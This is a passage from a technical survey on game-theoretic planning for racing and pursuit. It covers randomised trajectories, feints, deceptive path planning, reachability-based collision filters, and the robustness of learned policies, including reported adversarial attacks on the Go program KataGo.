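A planner choosing between two options only has to find one probability, but a real car can follow infinitely many trajectories, so the planner cannot list a probability for each. Adding noise to the best trajectory doesn't help much, because if that trajectory passes on the inside, the slightly altered one will too. Averaging an inside pass and an outside pass is worse, because the resulting trajectory runs into the back of the leading car.

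*Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a pursuer and an evader who each choose a position between −1 and 1. The pursuer wants to minimise the squared distance between them, and the evader wants to maximise it. No pair of fixed positions is an equilibrium, because the pursuer should go wherever the evader is, and the evader should then move to the far end. In the solution, the evader chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the pursuer waits at 0, where the evader never goes. The squared distance is then always 1. The pursuer cannot do better, because any other position $x$ gives an average of $1 + x^2$.

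Designers often add another cost or reward so that the game has an equilibrium. If the evader in this example also gains from being far from the centre, two local equilibria appear, with both players at −1 or both at 1. But if the pursuer computes one equilibrium and the evader computes the other, one player ends up at −1 and the other at 1.

Peters and colleagues instead let each player prepare several trajectories and choose between them at random. They call this a lifted game, and their program optimises the trajectories together with the probabilities:

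1. A neural network for each player takes both players' current states and proposes a few reference signals, such as sequences of accelerations.
2. An optimiser turns each reference into the closest trajectory that the player can physically follow.
3. The program calculates the cost $A_{ij}$ of every pairing of the pursuer's trajectory $i$ with the evader's trajectory $j$.
4. It solves the resulting table as a game, which gives the probabilities $q_i$ and $r_j$ with which the players should choose their trajectories.
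5. During training, it adjusts the pursuer's network to reduce the expected cost $\sum_{i,j} q_i r_j A_{ij}$ and the evader's network to increase it.

The adjustment in the last step accounts for how changing a trajectory alters both the probabilities and the costs. The second step always enforces the physical limits, so even a badly trained network produces trajectories that are physically possible, though poor. Training from scratch by self-play took less than three minutes on a laptop, and a trained planner needed 2 milliseconds per plan.

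Peters and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game of tag between two points moving inside a pentagon, with limits on speed and acceleration. They first gave the evader 20 ready-made trajectories and compared two kinds of pursuer from 50 starting positions. A pursuer with two learned trajectories did better than one that mixed between 20 randomly sampled ones, so the choice of candidate trajectories evidently matters more than their number.

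They then ran a tournament between players that randomised and players that computed a single trajectory. The table shows the average distance between the players, adjusted for how hard each accelerated. Higher numbers favour the evader. In the first set of games, the players followed one 20-step plan from each of 100 starts. In the second, they replanned every 9 steps.

| Pursuer | Evader | One plan | Replanning |
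|---|---|---|---|
| Randomises | Randomises | 1.577 | 1.360 |
| Randomises | Single trajectory | 1.502 | 1.289 |
| Single trajectory | Randomises | 1.672 | 1.463 |
| Single trajectory | Single trajectory | 1.370 | 0.903 |

The evader did better by randomising, whether or not the pursuer randomised too. With replanning, randomising raised the evader's score against the single-trajectory pursuer by 62%. The pursuer gained from randomising only when the evader also randomised. Against a predictable evader, it did better by heading straight for the interception, just as the chasing car should exploit a leading car that always covers the same side. Replanning lowered all four scores because the pursuer could respond soon after seeing which way the evader had gone.

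The evader that planned only a single trajectory did better than theory predicts for a fully predictable player. Peters and colleagues attribute this to the solver's random starting guesses, which led the two players to different local solutions and made the evader slightly unpredictable by accident.

The method has run only in simulation and with two players, and each candidate trajectory is open-loop.

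In some games, players need to randomise among only a few actions. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, study zero-sum games in which one player knows the true objective and the other knows only a list of possibilities. They prove that, under mild conditions, at any moment the informed player needs to randomise among at most as many actions as there are possible objectives, and the other player among at most one more. With two possible objectives, the informed player needs at most two actions and the other at most three, even though each could choose from infinitely many. This let them solve a simplified American football play with 22 players and ten time steps in 30 minutes on a laptop. That is far too slow for use during a contest, but a conventional solver would have to search about $10^{440}$ possibilities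 even with only ten values for each control.

Extra candidates help only if the opponent cannot cover several of them at once. *Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games* (Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron, 2016) considers a traveller crossing a network where an enemy has set one ambush. If at most $k$ routes can cross the network without sharing a junction, the traveller should choose among those $k$ routes with equal probability, and will meet the ambush with probability $1/k$. Adding a route that shares a junction with one of them does not reduce the risk.

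### Feints

A feint starts like one move, draws a response, and then becomes a different move. Suppose the chasing car moves towards the inside and the leading car goes across to cover it. If the chasing car can still switch to the outside, its chance of passing is 50%, compared with 35% for the mixture. The feint is worthwhile if the detour reduces the chance of passing by less than 15 percentage points. But the chasing car has to follow through on some of its early moves to the inside, because if they were all feints, the leading car would stay on the outside and the pass would succeed only 20% of the time.

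*Character Animation in Two-Player Adversarial Games* (Wampler, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) is an early computed example. It describes controllers for video-game characters that play tag and fight with swords. Both characters choose a movement at the same moment and cannot change it for a quarter to a third of a second. The program estimates the long-term value of each pair of movements and calculates the best probability for each movement, as in the corner example but with more rows and columns. Estimating the values took several hours on a cluster of 30 computers, but choosing a movement during play took about a hundredth of a second.

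In tag, the runner learned to lead the chaser in one direction and then quickly turn away. It also took very quick steps when the chaser was close, which let it dodge to either side. In the sword fight, characters began one attack and switched to another. The designers had included movements that allowed this switch, but they had not defined a feint as a move or told the characters when to use one.

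Wampler and colleagues compared this with a controller that chose at random from the three highest-valued actions, which often picked obviously wrong movements. The best amount of randomness varies from moment to moment, since a runner with the chaser directly behind should simply run, while one facing a tackle should be equally ready to dodge left or right.

The opponent's reaction time limits what a feint can achieve. When the characters could choose a new movement every 0.1 seconds, they stopped randomising, because each could correct a wrong response before it mattered. A slow giant chasing a small player could not mislead the player either. A feint works only if the attacker can change direction before the defender can recover. The researchers judged the controllers by watching the animations, so they have no figures for how often feints succeeded.

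### A mover with a hidden goal

A mover can disguise its destination for most of a journey, whereas a feint lasts only a moment. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, distinguish exaggeration, in which the mover pretends to head for a decoy, from ambiguity, in which it makes all the possible goals look about equally likely. They assume the mover knows how the observer makes its predictions. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, drop this assumption and consider an observer that knows the mover may be deceiving it.

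In their game, an attacker travels across a network to one of two goals. The defender knows the initial probability of each goal but not which one is the attacker's. After each step, the defender sends resources to one of the goals and can never move them. A longer step takes more time, so the defender gets more resources to send. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal, so it has reason to be both quick and misleading. If the defender knew the goal, the total there would equal the attacker's shortest distance to it.

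The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player does the best it can at every point in the game given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the players' strategies. The defender must therefore consider how often an attacker with each goal would make the movement it has just seen, including when the movement is meant to deceive. Rostobaya and colleagues use a weak version of this equilibrium, which does not restrict the defender's beliefs after movements that no attacker would make in equilibrium.

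The defender's strategy turns out to be simple. Call the goal that was more likely at the start goal 1, and let $c_t$ be the shortest distance to it that the attacker has reached by time $t$. After a step of length $w_t$, the defender sends its resources to goal 1 with probability

$$\frac{c_{t-1} - c_t}{w_t},$$

and otherwise to goal 2. If a step of length 2 brings the attacker 2 units closer to goal 1 than it has ever been, the defender certainly reinforces goal 1. If the step brings it only 1 unit closer, the probability is one-half. Retreating and covering the same ground again counts for nothing.

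On average, each step therefore adds resources to goal 1 equal to the attacker's new progress towards it. When the attacker arrives, these average amounts add up to its starting distance from the goal, whatever route it took. An attacker heading for goal 1 therefore cannot gain from a detour, even though the defender never tries to detect deception.

An attacker heading for goal 2 can still gain by first making progress towards goal 1. Suppose the initial probabilities are 0.6 for goal 1 and 0.4 for goal 2. An attacker with goal 2 always takes this disguised route. An attacker with goal 1 chooses randomly, leaving the route early one-third of the time and staying on it longer two-thirds of the time. If the defender sees the attacker stay, the two goals are equally likely, because $0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.4$.

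In a test on a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles, the equilibrium defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal, while a defender that inferred the goal by assuming efficient motion placed 11. The averages are close because two large differences nearly cancel. When the true goal was goal 1, the equilibrium defender placed 15 units there and the inferring defender placed 8.33. When it was goal 2, the equilibrium defender placed 6 and the inferring defender placed 15. The attacker used its equilibrium strategy, so the test does not show how much an attacker could gain by adapting to a defender that assumes efficient motion.

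### When disguise pays

Disguise is most useful when the routes to the possible goals stay together for a long way. From some starting positions, Rostobaya and colleagues found that the attacker's best plan was to go straight to its goal. They also tested 200 random maps at each obstacle density. More obstacles reduced the attacker's average advantage but made it vary more, because some obstacles kept the routes together and others forced them apart early. Ambiguity worked better than exaggeration, though the equilibrium strategy beat both. On maps without obstacles, the defender did no worse by assuming efficient motion.

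A mover eventually has to go to its goal. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes an earlier result that every path has a last deceptive point. Once the mover is within a certain distance of the goal, further deception isn't worthwhile, and it should head straight there.

A move made too early also gives the opponent time to respond. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) computes strategies for a game in which one player crosses a grid towards a line that another defends. The crossing player makes no sideways moves at first, since the defender could match them, but makes random ones near the end, when the defender has no time to follow. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses a simplified football match-up to find positions and beliefs for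 which the attacker should make random deceptive moves, and others for which it should not.

The later football study, *Solving Football*, also examines a game in which two players each try to finish closer to a target than the other, but only one knows which target is real. The informed player should head for the average of the possible targets until a critical time, then turn towards the real one. The critical time depends on the length of the game, how the players can move, and what each movement costs. If it falls at or before the start of the game, hiding the target has no value and the player should go straight to it. In the simulated football play, the attacking team hid its choice between a run and a throw for 0.5 seconds. Coaching analyses estimate that a real play becomes clear after about a second.

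An opponent can also hide its abilities. *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Milzman and Maity, 2026) simulates an evader that is stronger along one of two axes, without the pursuer knowing which. To hide this, the evader has to move as if the other axis were the stronger one, so it cannot fully use its strength. The pursuer starts with much better control, but its control declines while the evader's improves. In all four versions of the game, the evader did best by hiding its stronger axis for a while and then using it. The more sudden the change in control, the closer to that change was the best time to start using the stronger axis.

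This result depends on a simplified model of what the players can do. Milzman and Maity note that theorists have barely developed perfect Bayesian equilibrium for continuous-time games. In their solution, the evader chooses a plan before learning which axis is stronger, and it might prefer a different plan once it knows.

### How an opponent can steer an estimate

The usual methods of inferring intent look for the goal or cost weights that would make the observed movements sensible. An opponent that knows this can choose movements that lead these methods to infer the wrong intent. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) models a team that tests hypotheses about its opponent's objective as observations arrive. The opposing team disturbs its own motion to mislead the test, while limiting how much this interferes with its main task.

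The leading car could mislead the chasing car in the same way. In the earlier inference example, a defender was expected to move 0.6 metres towards the inside, and observations had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Suppose the leading car intends to defend but holds its line exactly until the chasing car attacks. Each observation of no movement multiplies the odds of a defence by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. Starting from even odds, two independent observations reduce the estimated probability of a defence to 1.8%.

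A pass on the inside costs 10 against a defender and 1 otherwise, so its expected cost now appears to be 1.16. The chasing car attacks on the inside, the leading car closes the gap, and the actual cost is 10. More accurate sensors would only make the chasing car more certain of its mistaken belief that the leading car won't defend.

### Defences and what they cost

The chasing car can allow for disguise when it interprets its observations. Suppose it expects half of all defenders to hold their line until the attack. The relative likelihood of the same two observations is then about 0.51 for a defender and 1 for a car that really is holding its line, which gives a 34% chance of a defence. The estimate never falls below one-third, however long the leading car holds its line.

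At 34%, the expected cost is 4.0 for passing on the inside, 3.3 for passing on the outside, and 3 for staying behind until the next straight. The chasing car should therefore stay behind. If the leading car really was holding its line, the cost of staying behind is 2 higher than that of a pass on the inside, which would have been only 1.

The right allowance for disguise depends on how often opponents use it, and they can change that in response. With these costs, the chasing car should attack on the inside only if the chance of a defence is below 22%. If the odds of a defence start out even, defenders could disguise their intent up to about 29% of the time before the chasing car had reason to stay behind. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium would jointly determine how often defenders disguise their intent and how cautious the chasing car is.

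A simpler allowance is to expect less efficient movement. In Savas and colleagues' model, a setting $\alpha$ controls how inefficient the observer expects movement to be. In a simplified version, getting $d$ units closer to a goal multiplies that goal's odds by $e^{d/\alpha}$. Suppose two goals start out equally likely, and the mover gets 2 units closer to one and no closer to the other. With $\alpha = 1$, the observer becomes 88% sure of the first goal. With $\alpha = 4$, it is only 62% sure, and with $\alpha = 100$, it has learned almost nothing. In the limit of very large $\alpha$, the mover cannot mislead the observer, so it takes the shortest route, but the observer cannot learn the goal from that route either.

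A player can also rely less on uncertain information. *Desensitization and Deception in Differential Games with Asymmetric Information* (2023) simulates a pursuit around an obstacle that one player knows more about than the other. The simulations suggest that the less informed player can reduce the harm from deception by choosing a strategy whose result depends less on what it does not know. Such a strategy would probably be slower when the player's original estimate was right.

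Faster reactions help against feints, as the video-game characters showed, but they cannot restore resources that a defender has already used or get a car to a position it can no longer reach in time.

An observer can also learn from past deceptions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 encounters in which an observer saw roughly the first half of a mover's path and guessed which of five goals it was heading for. The observer then learned the true goal and retrained. Movers that repeated the same deceptive path fooled it at first but soon lost their advantage. A mover that adapted to the observer's learning kept its goal hidden for longer but took slightly longer paths. When a pursuer used the observer's guesses to chase the mover, it made more captures over time against every method, including the adaptive one. Learning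 therefore works as a defence, but this observer had hundreds of encounters and always learned the true goal afterwards. In a race, an observer gets far fewer examples and may not learn what a driver intended if the attack never happens.

Learning can also expose an observer to a new kind of deception, in which the player builds up an expectation and then exploits it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this against opponents that predict a player's next move from how often the player has made each move before. It defines the deception bonus as the extra payoff from the best deceptive plan over the best fixed mixture of moves.

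Suppose the leading car counts past attacks in this way. It covers the inside whenever more than 37.5% of them have been on the inside, and otherwise covers the outside. A chasing car that knows this rule can always attack the uncovered side. Its share of inside attacks stays close to 37.5%, exactly as in the equilibrium, but it now passes

$$0.375 \times 0.6 + 0.625 \times 0.5 = 0.54$$

of the time instead of 0.35, a bonus of about 19 percentage points. The leading car can remove the bonus by ignoring the record and tossing a coin. It would then concede 35% against every opponent, including one that always attacks on the inside, which it could have held to 10%. Against an unfamiliar opponent, the coin toss is the safer start, and the leading car should depart from it only when it has good evidence that a habit is real.

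## Preventing collisions when the model of the opponent is wrong

A leading car that disguises its intent can draw the chasing car into a gap that is about to close. Even if the chasing car's plan is an exact equilibrium that keeps the two trajectories safely apart, the opponent's trajectory is only a prediction. The opponent may deviate from it by mistake or because its cost function differs from the one the planner assumed. Rowold and colleagues' open-loop planner sometimes collided with a feedback opponent even though it knew the opponent's exact cost function. A safeguard against collisions therefore has to start from everything the opponent can do, including moves the planner considers unlikely.

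### The gap behind another car

Suppose the chasing car is directly behind the leading car and both are travelling at 30 m/s. The leading car can brake at 15 m/s², which would stop it in $30^2/(2\times 15) = 30$ metres. The chasing car takes 0.1 seconds to react and can brake at 12 m/s², so it needs

$$0.1\times 30 + \frac{30^2}{2\times 12} = 40.5 \text{ metres}.$$

To be safe whatever the leading car does, it must stay at least 10.5 metres behind. The required gap depends heavily on how hard the chasing car assumes its opponent might brake:

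| Hardest braking assumed | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0.04 m |
| 10 m/s² | 0.3 m |
| 12 m/s² | 3.0 m |
| 13 m/s² | 5.9 m |
| 15 m/s² | 10.5 m |

If the leading car never brakes harder than 5 m/s², the chasing car needs practically no gap, because its stronger brakes make up for the delay almost at once. The required gap grows quickly when the leading car can brake harder than the chasing car.

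A gap of 10.5 metres is a large disadvantage in a race, because a chasing car that is 2 m/s faster takes 5.25 seconds to close it. The leading car covers 158 metres in that time. On a shorter straight, the chasing car would reach the next corner before it drew level.

Even the cautious figure depends on a model of the opponent's brakes and tyres. If the leading car could actually brake at 16 m/s², the gap would have to be 12.4 metres. But engineers can estimate braking ability much more reliably than the opponent's intentions.

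### States from which the opponent can force a collision

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability extends this calculation to vehicles that can also steer. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game in which one player tries to keep the system out of a set of unsafe states and the other tries to drive it in. For two aircraft, the unsafe states might be those in which they are less than five miles apart horizontally. The method finds the larger set of states from which one aircraft could get that close no matter what the other does.

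Let $\ell(x)$ be the clearance between the two vehicles in state $x$, with a negative value for a collision. Let $V_k(x)$ be the smallest clearance that the ego agent can guarantee from step $k$ to the end of the horizon. At the last step, $V$ equals $\ell$. At every earlier step,

$$V_k(x) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u}\min_{d} V_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,u,d)\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

where $u$ is the ego agent's input, $d$ is the opponent's and $f$ gives the next state. For each $u$, the program finds the reply $d$ that leaves the lowest value, then picks the $u$ for which that lowest value is highest. The guaranteed clearance is either this number or the present clearance, whichever is smaller. The opponent chooses after seeing $u$, so the calculation errs on the side of caution. If $V$ is negative, the opponent can force a collision within the horizon.

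As the time steps shrink, this rule becomes a differential equation named partly after Isaacs:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} = \min\Bigl\{0,\; \max_{u}\min_{d} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)\Bigr\}, \qquad V(x,0)=\ell(x).$$

Here $t$ is the length of the horizon, $f$ is now the rate at which the state changes, and $\nabla V$ describes how the guaranteed clearance varies with each state variable. A longer horizon gives the opponent more time, so $V$ either falls or stays the same as $t$ grows.

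The car-following example has only three state variables, the gap and the two speeds, so a few lines of arithmetic were enough. Most problems require a program that calculates $V$ at every point of a grid covering all possible states, and each extra state variable multiplies the number of points. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that takes 9 milliseconds for a standard pursuit problem with three state variables, and 16 milliseconds for a problem with four on a grid of 31 points per variable. Such calculations traditionally took minutes or hours, so engineers did them in advance, and the stored result became unreliable if the wind or the vehicle's behaviour changed.

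The computation would still take too long for two cars with four state variables each. A grid of 31 points per variable has about 920,000 points in four dimensions and 850 billion in eight. If computing time grew only in proportion to the number of points, 16 milliseconds would become about four hours. Describing one car's position and heading relative to the other's reduces the problem to five variables, which would take about half a second, but a realistic tyre model adds more variables.

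### How a safety filter steps in

A safety filter checks each command from the planner and changes any that could lead to a state from which a collision is unavoidable. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that checks the command, a fallback policy that can keep the vehicle safe, and a rule for intervening. Reachability supplies the monitor, because the sign of $V$ shows whether a state is safe, and the fallback, which is the input that maximises the guaranteed clearance.

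The simplest filter leaves the planner's commands unchanged until the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set, then switches to the fallback. The planner could drive the chasing car freely until the gap fell to 10.5 metres, and the filter would then brake hard. This restricts the planner as little as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that if the planner keeps driving towards the edge, the vehicle can move erratically as control switches between the planner and the fallback.

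A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual. If $h$ measures the safety margin, the filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

so the margin may shrink only slowly when little of it remains. Suppose the margin is the distance beyond the required gap and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. With 4 metres to spare, the margin may shrink by at most 2 metres per second, and with 1 metre to spare, by half a metre per second. Among the inputs that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's request. The drawback is that engineers have no general recipe for finding a valid $h$, and many valid choices rule out states that are in fact safe.

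Either filter works only if the vehicle starts in a safe state and its own brakes and steering perform as modelled. No filter can protect a leading car from a faster car that deliberately rams it from behind. If the opponent's allowed actions include ramming, the leading car may have no safe states at all, so the designer has to exclude some physically possible actions, for example by assuming that the opponent will obey right-of-way rules.

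### Learning the safe set

A neural network can approximate $V$ without a grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, divide the horizon into short windows and work backwards, training a network for the last window, freezing it, and using its values as the starting point for the window before. To find the best inputs, they try the highest and lowest setting of each control and compare the values of the resulting states. They also penalize classifying a dangerous state as safe more heavily than the opposite error.

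In one test, two cars approach each other through a passage narrowed by a stranded vehicle, a problem with ten state variables. The learned policy failed in 286 of 100,000 simulated runs, while two earlier learning methods nearly always failed. The test shows that the method can handle ten variables, but because the cars were cooperating, it doesn't show that the method protects a car from an opponent.

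Feng and colleagues then used a learned filter to keep a small simulated race car off the track walls while a deliberately poor controller drove it. In 50 trials of 40 seconds, the filtered car never crashed, either on tracks used in training or on new ones, and averaged more than 9 m/s. Without the filter, the car crashed in 56% of trials on the familiar tracks and 48% on the new ones. Fifty trials without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6%, and the tracks had no other cars.

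The errors of a learned filter matter more when there is an opponent. Feng and colleagues' statistical check on the passage problem shows with near certainty that at most 1% of the states in the certified region lead to a violation. An opponent can steer the vehicle towards those states, whereas the same error rate may be acceptable if the vehicle encounters states at random. Jang and Xiao (2026) write in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that ordinary training makes errors in both directions, so a network can label dangerous states safe, without any warning, when obstacles are arranged in rare ways. Their method searches for counterexamples during training and biases the remaining error towards caution. On a drone with ten state variables, it led to markedly fewer collisions than other methods.

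### Overtaking with a filter

A filter designed only to avoid collisions can keep a car from ever overtaking. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned filters in 1,000 simulated two-lap races each. The ego car and its opponents used the same driving policy, but only the ego car had a filter. A pass counted if the ego car stayed ahead for 5 seconds, after which a new opponent appeared further along the track.

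| What the filter protects | Races without a collision | Passes per race | Time for two laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 98.2% | 1.00 | 111.4 s |
| Avoiding collisions and getting ahead | 56.8% | 3.59 | 116.4 s |
| Avoiding collisions, getting ahead and staying there | 98.0% | 9.63 | 97.4 s |

The collision-only filter tended to leave the car stuck behind a slower opponent. Adding the goal of getting ahead produced more passes but also many more crashes, because the filter's objective did not include keeping the car safe once it was in front. Oh and colleagues' filter first learns the positions from which the car can safely hold its lead, then the positions from which it can reach one of those. It changes the planner's commands only as much as necessary to keep a safe and lasting pass possible.

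The best filter allowed nearly ten times as many passes with almost the same collision rate, which shows that much of the performance lost to caution came from how the filter's task was defined. But the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar opponents, because the opponents always followed one fixed policy and the simulation had no disturbances. In a separate test, a simulated four-legged robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap while a learned adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons of force. With the new filter, it landed and stayed safe in 86.9% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for the collision-only filter, which rarely let it jump at all. Oh and colleagues prove that their filter works if the values are exact, but note that the proof does not automatically cover values learned by a network.

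### Relaxing the worst case with an estimate of intent

A filter can also become less cautious by ruling out actions the opponent seems unlikely to take. On a long straight, a leading car has little reason to brake, so the chasing car's filter might assume that the leader brakes at no more than 5 m/s², which lets the chasing car follow closely. Near the corner, the filter would raise this limit to 15 m/s². It has to do this early, because a car that is 2 metres behind when the limit rises is already in a state that the filter classifies as unsafe.

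If the lower limit is wrong, the chasing car has no time to correct the mistake. If it is 2 metres behind when the leading car brakes at 15 m/s², it will hit the leading car 0.84 seconds later, with a speed difference of 3.7 m/s. A larger gap that is still too small can make the impact worse, because the speed difference has longer to build up. From 8.3 metres, the chasing car hits the leading car at 7.2 m/s, just as the leading car comes to a stop.

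Small risks also add up over a race. If the leading car has a 1% chance of braking unexpectedly on each approach to a corner, a chasing car that relies on the lower limit has an 18% chance of being caught out at least once in 20 approaches.

Observing the opponent may not reduce this risk, because a driver can hide a plan to brake, just as a defender can hold its line until the attack. A filter can limit the harm by ignoring an intent only when its probability falls below a strict threshold, but this is only as reliable as the model that produces the probability. A more complex filter treats the belief about the opponent as part of the state. This lets it account for evidence that will arrive while the car still has time to react, but it requires more state variables.

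Estimates of intent are safest when they change how the planner drives but not the safety filter's limits. For example, the chasing car could use its estimate to decide which side to attack, while the filter still allowed for hard braking by the car ahead. A wrong estimate would then lose the car time but not cause a crash. The car could not follow as closely, though, so a racing team may choose to accept more risk.

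### Limits inside the planner

A filter checks one command at a time, whereas a planner that includes the safety limit can plan its whole trajectory to respect that limit. When approaching a slower car, such a planner would move sideways early, while a filter might let the vehicle close up directly behind the car and then brake. In predictive control, the planner can require every plan to end in a state known to be safe. If it finds such a plan, the vehicle is safe now, because it could carry out that plan to the end. Wang and colleagues call this an implicit certificate, since the planner does not have to compute the whole safe set.

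A planner can prevent collisions despite a wrong model of the opponent only if its plan allows for everything the opponent might do. Most of the racing planners described earlier enforce a minimum distance from one predicted trajectory, so they can't guarantee that distance if the prediction is wrong. Qin and colleagues allow for small departures from the prediction within the game, but this helps only up to the size of departure the designer chose. A stricter approach uses the reachable set as a hard constraint. Weekly and Bayen cite an earlier planner, DualGuard MPPI, which samples many trajectories and applies a precomputed reachable set in this way. Their faster solver would let such a planner update the set while driving.

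Hard limits can also leave the planner without a solution, either because no safe plan exists or because the solver ran out of time. The car needs a safe action in either case, and a filter with a stored fallback provides one. It therefore makes sense to use the planner to avoid the limit and the filter to cover the cases where the planner fails.

### Avoiding obstacles by limiting regret

Worst-case methods prepare for disturbances that may never occur. In *Online Learning for Obstacle Avoidance*, Snyder, Booker and colleagues (2023) instead design a controller that adjusts a robot's corrections in response to the disturbances it observes. The controller aims for low regret, the difference between its total score and that of the best fixed correction rule chosen in hindsight. The score rewards distance from obstacles and penalizes large corrections. They prove that total regret over $T$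 steps grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per step shrinks as the run gets longer.

They compared this controller with a route planner that replanned once a second and with a reachability planner. A simulated racing vehicle had to pass a series of fixed obstacles while one of three kinds of disturbance pushed it off course. The table gives the share of failures.

| Planner | Random pushes | Regular back-and-forth pushes | Adversarial pushes |
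|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary route planner | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Low regret | 6% | 4% | 26% |
| Reachability | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low-regret controller did far better than the ordinary planner, but it still failed in about a quarter of the adversarial cases. In mild conditions, where it was supposed to be more efficient than reachability, its average cost was lower for random pushes (0.51, compared with 0.55) and regular ones (0.49, compared with 0.59), but both differences are within the spread of the results. With adversarial pushes, reachability was safer and had a lower cost.

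A bound on regret also doesn't limit collisions, because one crash hardly changes a total over a thousand steps, and the best fixed rule might have crashed too. The comparison with that rule assumes that the disturbances would have been the same whatever the robot did, but in a race the opponent would have responded differently to a different rule. The method also assumes that departures from the planned path follow linear dynamics, which poorly describe a car sliding at the limit of its grip. It is better suited to wind, delays and rough ground than to a rival, and it would still need a filter where a single collision is unacceptable.

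### Learned policies against unfamiliar opponents

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no explicit model of its opponent, but it learns an implicit one from the opponents it trains against. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four drone-racing policies together in simulation. The policies learned to avoid each other almost perfectly by settling on different racing lines. When each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average, because the policies had learned to avoid only the lines their training partners flew.

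Geles and colleagues therefore trained another policy in a league. Its opponents were earlier versions of itself three-quarters of the time and otherwise came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, including some that ignored other drones. In races against copies of itself, with one to eight drones on the track, the league policy crashed in 23.3% of cases on average. Policies trained alone crashed in 78.0%, though they could not observe their opponents. The league policy was only 0.03 seconds a lap slower in races against mixed opponents. Training against varied opponents helps, but the league policy still completed only 56% of the race on average with eight drones, twice as many as it had trained with.

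A weak opponent can still be dangerous if its behaviour is unfamiliar. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) raced several drone policies against one another in a real arena. One policy flew so badly outside simulation that it lost to every other opponent, yet their best policy crashed in all three races against it, twice while clearly ahead. They attribute the crashes to behaviour that was absent from the better policy's training.

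Some policies do cope with a new opponent. *End2Race* (2025) tested three methods for small simulated race cars against a reactive controller that was new to all of them, and all three stayed safe in more than 90% of 12-second encounters. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one sensible opponent, and a failure rate of several percent per encounter would soon end a long race.

### Opponents trained to find a weakness

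The hardest opponent for a learned policy is one trained to beat it. The policy's exploitability is how much such an opponent can gain. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in the board game Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes attackers that win more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, although amateurs can easily beat the attackers. The attackers win by leading KataGo into positions it badly misjudges.

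Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

- Training on examples of the known attack stopped the original attacker completely. After further training, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, the attacker won 92% of its games again.
- Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender produced a program that beat nearly all the attacks it had seen. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of its games. It did less well when the defender searched more moves ahead.
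- Replacing the type of neural network left the same weakness in place.

Most successful attacks were variations on a single pattern that human players quickly learn to handle. The defended programs had learned to resist particular versions of it, but not the pattern in general. The defences made attacks require more resources and sometimes made them less effective, but none made the program reliably safe from a new attacker.

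Training against attackers is harder in a race because both cars lose in a crash. An attacker rewarded only for the ego car's failure could ram it, which would teach the ego car little about racing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method that prevents such self-sabotage, and training with it produced more robust policies in small simulated games. In one game, the attacker learned that its opponent always relied on the two moving around each other clockwise, and it could block the opponent by breaking this convention, without doing anything unreasonable. Two racing policies could easily share such a convention about which car takes which side of a corner.

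The Go attackers could query the program they were attacking as often as they liked during training, which most racing teams could not do. A rival that sees a car only on race days has far less to learn from, but one that obtains a copy of the car's software could practise against it in simulation. Even then, a collision filter would protect the car from some of its policy's mistakes, but the rival could learn to exploit the filter too, for example by braking or moving across just enough to make the car abandon an overtaking attempt.

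## Testing the planner in simulation and on the track

It is better to start testing on an empty track and add one difficulty at a time than to start with an opponent trained to beat the planner, which is the hardest test available in simulation. If the car loses to that opponent, its engineers cannot tell whether it chose bad tactics, misread the opponent or was slower through the corners.

### From an empty track to an adaptive opponent

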